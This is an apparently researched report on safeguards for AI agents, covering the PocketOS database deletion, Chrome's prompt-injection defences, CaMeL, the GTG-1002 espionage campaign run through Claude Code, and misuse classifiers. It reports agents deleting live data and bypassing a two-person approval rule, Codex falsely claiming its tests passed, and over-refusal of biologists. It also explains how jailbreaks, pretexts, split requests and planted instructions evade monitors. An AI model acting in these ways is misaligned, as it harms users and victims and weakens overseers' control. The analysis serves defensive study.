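Crane restored a three-month-old backup. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had recovered the missing data by April 27.

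Crane wrote his account before the recovery and believed that deleting the volume had also deleted the newer backups, as Railway's documentation warned it would. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster. The recovery shows that a usable copy survived, but PocketOS could neither see nor restore it for three days, so it only partly protected a business that had customers to serve in the meantime.

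Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and to backups. This would probably have been enough for PocketOS, since Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. It would help less if an agent deleted something that nobody looked at for a week.

Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent that can send a delete command can probably type a name too. He also suggests requiring approval through a separate channel, such as a text message, which is stronger if the agent cannot read the messages.

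An agent with too much access can also get past a human check. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 incident in which Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. It bypassed the rule requiring two people to approve production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. Amazon's rule seems to have had the same weakness as Lemkin's freeze, at least for anyone with that engineer's permissions.

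### The exposure at Meta

Backups can restore deleted data but cannot undo a leak. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours. Their one-sentence account does not say what the agent did, who could see the data, or whether a person or an automated alert caught the exposure.

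These details determine which check failed. If the agent changed the access settings itself, narrower permissions could have stopped it. If an employee changed them on the agent's advice, a check on the agent's tool calls would have found nothing wrong, because the employee took the harmful action. The system that held the data would then have needed its own protection, such as requiring a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive records to more people. These are inferences about what could have helped, not accounts of what happened at Meta.

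Meta restored the restrictions after two hours, much sooner than the eight weeks OpenAI took to discover its model's access to the Medicare statistics service. But anyone who copied the data during those two hours would still have it.

Srikumar and Nguyen consider the objection that companies should restrict agents instead of monitoring them, and reply that monitoring is still needed for failures nobody predicted. That is true, but it does not excuse the arrangements at Replit and PocketOS. Accidental deletion of live data is a familiar danger, and engineers at both companies could have restricted deletion without foreseeing what would lead an agent to do it.

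### An experiment with a rules file and a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested how much a written rules file changes what coding agents do, and compared it with a gate that blocks forbidden requests. He published his predictions and analysis code before the main run. In one of four types of test, an agent with an expired credential could find a more powerful token nearby, along with an administrative command that destroyed data, much as in the PocketOS case. The other three involved a service that refused access, a planted instruction, and a recommendation to install an invented software package.

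Dhuri ran these tests on three agents with a 278-word rules file, no file, or a neutral file of the same length. He switched off the agents' own permission prompts. The gate was ordinary software between the agent and a simulated service, and it used no AI model.

With the gate in place, agents attempted a forbidden request in 3 of 45 runs without the rules file and 2 of 45 with it. All five attempts came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, and the gate blocked them all. A difference of one attempt is almost no evidence about whether the file helped. Dhuri had decided in advance to give no verdict on fewer than 20 runs. He had only 15 for each combination of test type and file condition, so he reached no verdict on any of his predictions about forbidden actions.

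Because of a mistake in his script, the gate was always on for runs with the rules file and runs with no file in the three tests that used the simulated service. Only runs with the neutral file went without it. In 7 of those 45 runs, a forbidden request reached the service, which refused it in three. The experiment therefore can't show how well the rules file works without a gate, as in Lemkin's case.

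The file may have had some influence. In all five relevant runs without it, OpenCode used an access token it had found. In five runs with it, no such token reached the service, though in one the agent tried an administrator's token and the gate blocked it. Dhuri considers five runs too few to establish whether the file made a difference.

The rules file also did some harm. It required agents to add idempotency keys, identifiers that stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, but also to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for these keys. Codex followed the first rule, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests of ordinary coding work fell from 99% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. In 11 of 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests had passed, although it failed more than half of the hidden tests.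 Its own tests had passed, so it was wrong about what the task required more than about the test results. Dhuri based the hidden tests on his own reading of the conflicting rules, and another author might have marked Codex less harshly.

The gate's perfect record is less impressive because Dhuri designed both the forbidden requests and the software that blocked them. A company also has to check that every route to a forbidden command passes through its gate, and Railway had overlooked its API.

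## Chrome's browsing agent: limiting what hostile web content can do

Restricting an agent's access to one database is easier than restricting what it does on the web, because a browser agent reads pages written by strangers and can act on sites where its user is already signed in. Google's Chrome agent, auto browse, runs on the company's Gemini models. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) dates the launch to January 28, 2026, and lists shopping among the agent's tasks. At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips*.

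Google published its security design seven weeks before the launch. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) names prompt injection as the main new threat to browsing agents and describes several layers of defence against it. Its illustrations show an agent shopping for a T-shirt. Suppose the user wants a plain blue one for under $25, and the browser is also signed in to the user's email and bank. The agent compares shirts at two online shops, puts one in the cart and goes to the checkout.

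### Limits on which sites the agent can use

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read a bank statement open in the next. An agent weakens this protection because it can read one site and type what it read into another.

Chrome's design therefore limits each task to two groups of sites, those the agent can only read and those where it can also click and type. A component called the gating function decides whether a site is relevant to the task, without seeing any web content. In the T-shirt task, the agent would be able to click and type on both shops' sites, might only be able to read a blog that reviews clothes, and would have no access to the bank's site. If a planted instruction in a customer review directs the agent to the user's email, the gating function should refuse,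 because buying a shirt does not involve email. The design also prevents the agent from seeing embedded adverts that come from unrelated sites. A web address can itself carry private data, so when the model writes an address itself, a fixed check lets it open the address only if it is a known public one.

The browser enforces these limits in software, but an AI model decides whether a new site is relevant, so the limits combine automated and AI-based oversight. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, note that it is unclear how Google determines relevance or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

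The first version was also weaker than the design. Parker writes that Google started by tracking only the writable sites, to see how the limits affected real tasks. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome around the time of the launch, its agent read frames embedded from other sites, which is consistent with a version that did not yet restrict reading. In Google's later account, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) repeats that Chrome confines the agent to relevant sites, but does not say whether Chrome now tracks the read-only sites too.

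Even with the full design, the agent could leak data to a permitted site. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five other browsing agents for this kind of leak. The user first did something private with the agent, such as checking a bank account, and then gave it a harmless task on a second site, where an attacker had planted an instruction. Their results for ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. A list of permitted sites would probably not have stopped these leaks, since the user had asked the agent to work on both sites. They did not test Chrome, whose other layers might have stopped some of the leaks.

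Private data can leak without an attacker. When the private page was embedded in another page and the user asked for a summary of everything on screen, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the private data every time. It did not copy the data when the user visited the two pages separately and neither contained a planted instruction.

Wang, Chen and colleagues built a defence that labels each piece of data with the site it came from and asks the user before the agent writes it anywhere else. In their tests it eliminated unauthorised transfers and slowed the agent by only 2% to 6%. But transfers the user approved did not count as violations, so the defence would have scored just as well with a user who approved everything. It would also interrupt ordinary tasks, such as collecting ingredients from a recipe site and adding them to an online grocer's cart.

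Berschadski also describes rules in Chrome's paid enterprise version that inspect the data an agent is moving and can block transfers of financial or personal information. These rules could catch some leaks that a list of sites would allow, but individual users don't have them.

### A second model that checks each action against the goal

The model that plans the agent's actions has to read the shops' pages, so a planted instruction can reach it. Google trains this model on known attacks and marks web content so that the model prioritizes the user's instructions. But Chrome's guidance for developers says it is "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", as Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* reports. The guidance also warns that trustworthy sites can carry hostile text in reviews and comments, which limiting the agent to certain sites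 cannot prevent.

A second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks every action that the planning model proposes. It receives the user's goal and a description of the action, but no raw page content. If text on a product page leads the planning model to propose adding a $200 gift card to the cart, the critic should veto the action because the user asked for a T-shirt. The planning model then gets feedback and tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user.

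Like auto mode's classifier, the critic lacks information that appears only on the page. Suppose a shop describes a polyester shirt as cotton, or invents hundreds of good reviews, and the agent adds the shirt to the cart based on those claims. The critic approves because the action, adding a blue T-shirt for $22, matches the user's request.

Parker claims only that web content cannot poison the critic directly. A hijacked planning model still proposes the actions, and an attacker might get it to propose one that looks like part of the shopping, such as typing the user's phone number into a form on the shop's site. Whether the critic would detect this depends partly on how much of the typed text it receives, which Parker does not specify. Google also built both models from Gemini, so they may make some of the same mistakes even though they receive different inputs.

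### A classifier for planted instructions

While the planning model works, a classifier scans each page for prompt injection. It can block actions based on content it flags as a deliberate attack, whereas auto mode's probe only adds a warning. In the T-shirt task, Chrome's classifier might flag the review containing the planted instruction before the agent acts on it.

The classifier looks for text that tries to direct the agent, so it may well miss false information that contains no instruction. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the example of a phishing site that imitates the user's bank and displays a false phone number. The agent may recognise the site as fake while reading it, but if the number stays in its chat history, it may give the number to the user weeks later as the bank's real one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome uses chat history across tabs, which is one condition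 for this error, but they did not demonstrate the whole attack. A shop that forgot to update a price can mislead the agent in the same way.

Parker acknowledges that the classifier will not flag everything malicious. The classifier is still useful alongside the critic because the two examine different evidence, as auto mode's two checks do.

### Confirmation by the user

Chrome asks the user for confirmation before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, including banking and medical ones, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent has no direct access to the passwords. Parker also writes that the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, and that Chrome uses both fixed rules and models to trigger confirmations. Berschadski says more firmly that Chrome requires approval before any high-stakes action. If a model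 has to recognise some of these actions, it will presumably miss a few.

In Google's illustration, the agent stops at the payment page and asks the user to take over. This is better than a "Buy this shirt?" prompt because the user sees the price, seller and delivery address on the shop's own page. A careful user can catch the wrong size or an unexpected gift card, but will not learn that the reviews were fake. A user who wanted to delegate the shopping may just click "Pay", and people in experiments have often approved dangerous actions.

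Confirmation also protects only against harms that involve a step Chrome asks the user to confirm. If the agent gives away a phone number while filling in a form, the number may have leaked before the agent reaches the checkout. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract a user's files by email without any action by the user, so the user had no chance to refuse.

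Chrome also shows a log of the agent's steps, and the user can stop the agent at any time. This helps with visible errors, such as the agent browsing shoes when that isn't part of its task, but only if someone is watching.

### What Google and others have measured

Neither Parker nor Berschadski reports how often attacks succeed against Chrome's agent, how often its checks block harmless actions, or how many tasks it completes. Google does measure attack success on automatically generated malicious sites to see whether each change to Chrome makes the agent safer. It also offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who find serious flaws.

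*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that security claims should report task performance, attack outcomes, and the versions and permissions tested. That standard is reasonable, but Google's two accounts do not meet it. They give good reasons to think the design helps, but no basis for estimating how much.

Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a test environment that could supply such figures. Engineers run auto browse against thousands of simulated websites and can plant instructions in text, images or hidden labels at any point in a task. When the agent types a site's real address, software secretly redirects it to the imitation, because an agent that suspects it is being tested may behave differently. The simulated sites also let Google repeat a test under identical conditions, which the live web does not allow.

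Independent evidence on Chrome is limited. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers and found that Chrome's agent refused to follow a simple instruction planted in a page. They attribute the refusal to the model's own guardrails, so it provides little evidence about the outer layers, and they warn that a more sophisticated attack might work. They concluded that Chrome met the other conditions for data theft between sites, and recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports on tests that the security company Zenity presented in August 2026. Zenity got Chrome's agent to take destructive actions but found it the best of the five it tested. Google patched every flaw Zenity reported.

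None of these tests shows what each layer contributes, and such evidence is commonly missing in this field. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found 3.9 times as many on attacks as on defences.

### CaMeL and its guarantee

Google says that CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, partly inspired the critic. CaMeL goes further than Chrome by never showing its planning model untrusted content. Chrome's planning model does read untrusted pages, and the critic, a second model, checks its proposals.

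*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model reads only the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a short program. For the T-shirt, the program might fetch the listings from both shops, extract the prices, and add the cheaper shirt to the cart if it costs less than $25. A second, quarantined model reads the listings and extracts the prices, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

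Suppose a listing contains an instruction to buy a gift card. This may fool the quarantined model, but the model can only return a wrong value, such as "$5" for a $40 shirt. The program has no step for buying gift cards, and nothing in the listing can add one. This guarantee, known as control-flow integrity, does not depend on a model recognising the attack, so it holds however the attacker words the instruction.

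The guarantee does not cover the values themselves, so the false price could still make the program choose the wrong shirt. CaMeL can also apply security policies to data, such as a rule that an address taken from the user's email may go only to the chosen shop. Someone has to write these policies, and a policy that lets the shop have the address cannot stop the shop from misusing it.

### The cost in completed tasks

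CaMeL works best when the planning model can predict what the task will involve. If a user writes "buy whatever my sister asks for in her email", the steps are in untrusted text that the planning model cannot read. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest in earlier tests with well-defined tools, such as functions for sending email and reading a calendar.

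Graphical interfaces are harder to plan for in advance, because an agent that clicks on a screen normally checks it after every step in case a cookie banner or login page has appeared. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out beforehand what to do in each likely situation. An average plan needed 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 in the earlier tests. About half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

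On OSWorld, a set of realistic computer tasks, this agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models without the restriction. If an unrestricted agent completed 70 tasks out of 100, for example, the protected one would complete about 40 at best. Some small open-source models performed up to 19% better with the restriction. But a company selling a shopping assistant would probably find the loss for the strongest models hard to accept, which may help explain why Google adopted a checking model and not all of CaMeL.

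Foerster and colleagues also found that false screen content could steer the agent. An attacker cannot add a new step to the plan, but a misleading image can make the agent take the wrong branch, for example by clicking an advert that looks like part of the page. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for confirmation, and devised attacks to get past both checks.

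### When one protected agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the records, a second coordinated the work, and a third sent the message. An instruction planted in the records did not change what the first two did, but the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

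Claude Code relies on its classifier to check what a main agent asks of a subagent. Peters-Gill and colleagues instead had agents send each other trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the untrusted data.

In their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. These results may understate the benefit of the separate channels, because the benchmark's attacks may rarely have exploited the gap between agents, and an attacker who knows about the gap can target it. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though only modestly fewer for the strongest models.

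### Whether constraints could replace monitoring

CaMeL is the best support for the objection that developers should constrain agents by design instead of monitoring them. A monitor has to recognise each attack and will sometimes fail, but a program without a step for buying gift cards will never buy one. Constraints also take effect before any harm occurs and do not depend on a person staying alert.

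A good constraint covers a whole class of failures, so developers need to predict only the class, not each case. Srikumar and Nguyen's reply that constraints cover only failures someone predicted is therefore only partly right. CaMeL's designers had to predict that untrusted text might contain instructions, but not the wording of any attack. Likewise, Chrome's limits on sites could stop an attack that nobody has seen before from reaching the user's bank.

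Limits on an agent's actions can still miss a class of attacks. CaMeL was originally designed for a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee did not carry over to systems with several agents. Limiting an agent's actions also does not verify that a shop's prices are true. Some limits are too restrictive, since an agent that could never send data from one site to another could not fill in a delivery address.

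Monitoring has a similar problem, because a classifier trained on known attacks may miss a new kind. A person or model reviewing whole runs is more likely to notice something unexpected, such as an agent that keeps choosing shirts from one unknown seller. Developers could then add a constraint against it. Parker describes continuous testing with simulated attacks but not routine review of users' sessions, so private customers are the people most likely to notice unexpected behavior in their own sessions.

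Cost is a weaker argument against monitoring than it used to be. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used a cascade to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. Human reviewers still cost money, so it makes sense to constrain whatever developers can foresee and save people's attention for the rest. A log and a later check may be enough when an agent buys a T-shirt that the user can return, but not when it could post the user's bank statement on a public site.

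## Deliberate misuse by users: the espionage campaign run through Claude Code

Chrome's safeguards protect users from hostile websites and rely on those users to confirm important steps, which doesn't work when the user is the attacker. Someone who tells an agent to break into a company's network will approve each step of the break-in. A classifier that mostly compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes, like auto mode's, may not flag the break-in either, because the actions match what the user wants. The victims are outsiders who can't see or stop the agent, so the company that provides the model has to watch for misuse.

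OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists Watch Mode among the safeguards against harmful requests from users, though supervision by the user is poorly suited to that risk. ChatGPT agent browses the web and runs code, and Watch Mode pauses its work on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, when the user stops paying attention. This might limit how many agents one criminal can run at once, but a criminal who is watching would still let the agent carry out his plan.

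### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

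The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks for Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators claimed to be employees of legitimate security firms and presented the tasks as defensive testing. Claude then looked for weaknesses in the targets' networks, exploited them, tested stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value.

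Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its shorter post of the same title, Anthropic says that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign. The operators approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The operators thus reserved human approval for the consequential steps, much as Google advises. This helped them because Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so they needed to check its work.

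Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because it was sustained. It does not say which signals revealed the group or how long the campaign had been running. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and worked with the authorities. Accounts it had not yet identified could presumably keep operating during that time. Anthropic later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

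### Weaknesses in the evidence

Almost everything known about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Its report names no victims and includes no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations could look for in their own systems. MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, lists the campaign but calls the group a "likely" China-linked actor, whereas Anthropic claims high confidence in the link. MITRE's entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it adds little independent support.

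Anthropic also doesn't explain how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure. It refers to the speed of the operation, the number of requests and patterns of activity, but the percentage depends on what one counts. In the example above, people did between about 1% and 14% of the work measured by time, but much more measured by the importance of the decisions, since they chose every target.

Anthropic originally wrote in its post that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The original error was serious because Anthropic uses the speed as evidence that Claude worked autonomously. Several requests per second is still too fast for a person typing, but a simple script can send them that quickly, so the speed alone does not show how much Claude decided for itself.

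Anthropic has a commercial interest in how readers interpret the case, and it argues in its report that the same abilities make Claude crucial for cyber defence. But announcing that its product was used to break into government agencies is also embarrassing, so the basic story is probably true, though the figures are less certain.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, does publish indicators of compromise for several operations. Outsiders can use these to check some of the report's claims, but not most of what happened inside Claude. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the report's claims still could not be verified.

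### Recognising an attack from many harmless requests

A request to list the services running on a server is routine for security testers working with the owner's permission. The session looks more worrying if it goes on to collect passwords and download a customer database, although a hired tester might do some of this too. If one account does this to thirty unrelated organisations in several countries, an innocent explanation becomes hard to believe. OpenAI's monitor for its own agents also examines sequences of actions, but a misuse investigation may have to connect many sessions and accounts.

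The 2026 cases suggest that splitting harmful work into smaller requests is now common. A group in Yemen that was developing guided rockets spread its requests over several sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. A Russian procurement manager asked for help with price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Anthropic describes these requests as "individually mundane", but together they formed a scheme to get around European export controls.

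Sometimes even a complete conversation looks normal. A Chinese company used Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and the deception was not visible in any single conversation. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

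An account also doesn't reliably identify who is using it. In spring 2026, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacktivist rotated the keys so that the requests blended in with those of the legitimate owners. The campaign broke into at least 14 of its 42 targets. In another case, a reseller passed requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. Investigators have to use evidence such as shared network addresses to separate people who share an account or connect accounts that belong to one person.

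### Classifiers, account-level signals and investigators

Classifiers can stop a dangerous exchange as it happens, but they usually have little information about the person behind the request. Account-level systems collect warning signs over a longer period and select accounts for review. Human investigators work out who is involved and what they want, and can ban accounts or warn victims. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combines automated scans of conversations with review by experts in biological threats. It also tries to stop banned users from returning, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

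One of Anthropic's biology cases shows the three working together. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can help develop vaccines, but the work would take place at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer service. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies.

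The platform's operator returned within days. The platform later used models with weaker safeguards for biology questions that Claude would refuse. Banning an account therefore makes misuse harder and more expensive but may not end it, particularly if other companies don't act on the same warning.

An investigation can prevent more harm when the harm develops slowly. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI's finding that someone developing a biological weapon would probably have to question the agent for weeks or months, which gives investigators time to notice. Cyberattacks can be much faster, and Anthropic describes breaches that took two to three hours. A ten-day investigation would be too late for the first target of such a campaign, though it might protect the thirtieth.

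OpenAI tested its enforcement process by feeding it two days of traffic from hired testers who were trying to get dangerous biological information. Every active tester ended up in the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. This shows that the process works on people trying hard to break the rules, but a patient attacker would make fewer suspicious requests. Threat reports can't show how often such attackers escape detection, because they describe only operations that somebody found. Anthropic discovered one Russian influence operation, for example, after a tip from outside researchers.

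### The cascade that screens for misuse

Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training sometimes fails. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were more susceptible to misuse in some tests where they operated a computer. Users can also try a jailbreak, a way of wording or arranging requests to get around a model's safeguards.

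Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen for jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what to allow and forbid. The first version used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* reported in 2025 that this added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An attacker could also get past this version by disguising the content so that neither the input nor the output looked dangerous on its own.

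*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's newer version, a cascade that judges both sides of an exchange together. The first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. Because the model produces these numbers anyway, the probe adds almost no computation and can check every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a second model reads the exchange. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second model.

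In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second model, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe had refused everything it flagged, users would have had about 110 times as many refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The percentage would be higher for a model that takes less compute to run.

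Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including a version of the original:

| Design | Cost relative to the original | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for both sides | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
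| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and convincing. The security improvement is less certain because it rests on a small count: testers found one serious weakness in the final design in about 198,000 attempts. At the original design's rate, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The weakness was a method that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. No tester found a method that did this for all eight.

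Anthropic also says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the 0.38% was an increase measured on only 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that it was not statistically significant. In the direct comparison above, refusals fell by only about a third. The 0.05% also includes any correct refusals, so it isn't quite a false-alarm rate.

The probe and the second model seem to miss relatively few of the same attacks. Their scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did, and together they let fewer attacks through than either did alone. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, studies a similar arrangement in which a probe runs first and a language model, which takes more compute, runs second.

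Blocking can also reduce the harm from users who stay on the service. Anthropic found a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models instead. Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical.

The constitutional classifiers cover weapons, not hacking, so they would not have been designed to detect GTG-1002's activity. Anthropic has separate cyber classifiers, but its report on the campaign gives no error rates for them.

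### The earlier monitor in ChatGPT agent

OpenAI had already used a two-stage monitor for biology when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier first flagged content about biology, and a reasoning model then assessed whether that content was dangerous enough to block. The monitor ran on all of the agent's traffic and checked the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer.

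| Stage | Share of relevant content caught | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Is it about biology? | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Is it dangerous? (difficult test cases) | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The second stage therefore missed about 16% of the dangerous cases in its test. Some of these were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, so the miss rate for ordinary dangerous requests was probably lower. But about 35% of its flags were wrong, and that share could well be higher in real use, where dangerous requests are much rarer. OpenAI says it chose to catch more dangerous content even though the monitor would sometimes block safe work.

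OpenAI's first stage checks for a topic, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. A biologist using ChatGPT agent would therefore repeatedly trigger the second stage, even if her work was harmless. Attackers have a harder time avoiding the second stage by sounding innocent, but biologists face more false alarms.

In four rounds of testing before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many dangerous questions. OpenAI says it patched them all. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's policy.

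### The privacy cost of watching accounts

To recognise a pattern over weeks, a provider has to keep records of what its customers did. Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to want their conversations deleted immediately. But the chikungunya platform hid what its users were doing by using a service with zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep the content. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention and checks on users' identities and institutions.

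The same report shows how much a provider can learn. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In its biology cases, it read unpublished grant applications and progress reports. It withheld the scientists' names because it does not claim they intended harm. Anthropic also says two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude. Its investigation therefore uncovered confidential material from people who had never chosen to use Claude.

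A cascade can reduce this intrusion because people read only the cases that software selects. But a false alarm may still lead a stranger to read someone's private work. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding in advance what a monitoring system records, who can see it and how long the operator keeps it. Such limits would also restrict investigators, who may not know which old session matters until they see a later one.

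### Blocking legitimate security and biology work

Even when the average refusal rate is low, a few professions can be refused much more often. If biology research made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean refusing 5% of biologists' exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. During tests of ChatGPT agent, biosafety experts reported 25 cases in which it was too cautious about safe biology.

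Security workers have a similar problem. GTG-1002 mostly used standard testing tools and claimed to be doing defensive work, so a provider that blocked everything resembling its requests would also block many honest testers. That could leave companies with more undiscovered weaknesses. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. The problem now affects general-purpose models too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the company's first general-purpose one with safeguards for high cyber capability.

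More accurate classifiers would help, but in some cases the request alone doesn't show whether the work is harmful. Anthropic describes two researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, apparently for medicines, although similar work could produce weapons. The classifier mostly let them continue because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic later banned the researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone can't allow beneficial work and prevent harmful work when both look the same.

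OpenAI and Anthropic therefore favour trusted access, in which a provider checks who users are and what they are working on before relaxing some restrictions. OpenAI's programme for ChatGPT agent was to give approved biologists detailed answers on research with both good and harmful uses, while still blocking help with weapons. This should wrongly block established laboratories less often, but independent researchers may find it harder to qualify. Attackers also have a reason to steal approved accounts. Anthropic reports that attackers have already tried to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes, so providers still have to monitor approved users.

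## Project Vend: customers who talk an agent into bad decisions

The GTG-1002 hackers got Claude's help partly by lying about who they were. In Project Vend, office workers used similar tricks to get free snacks from a Claude agent. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, had put the agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and many customers enjoyed talking it into bad deals.

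### How the shop worked

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, describes an AI agent that ran a small shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices, searched the web for products, kept notes and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

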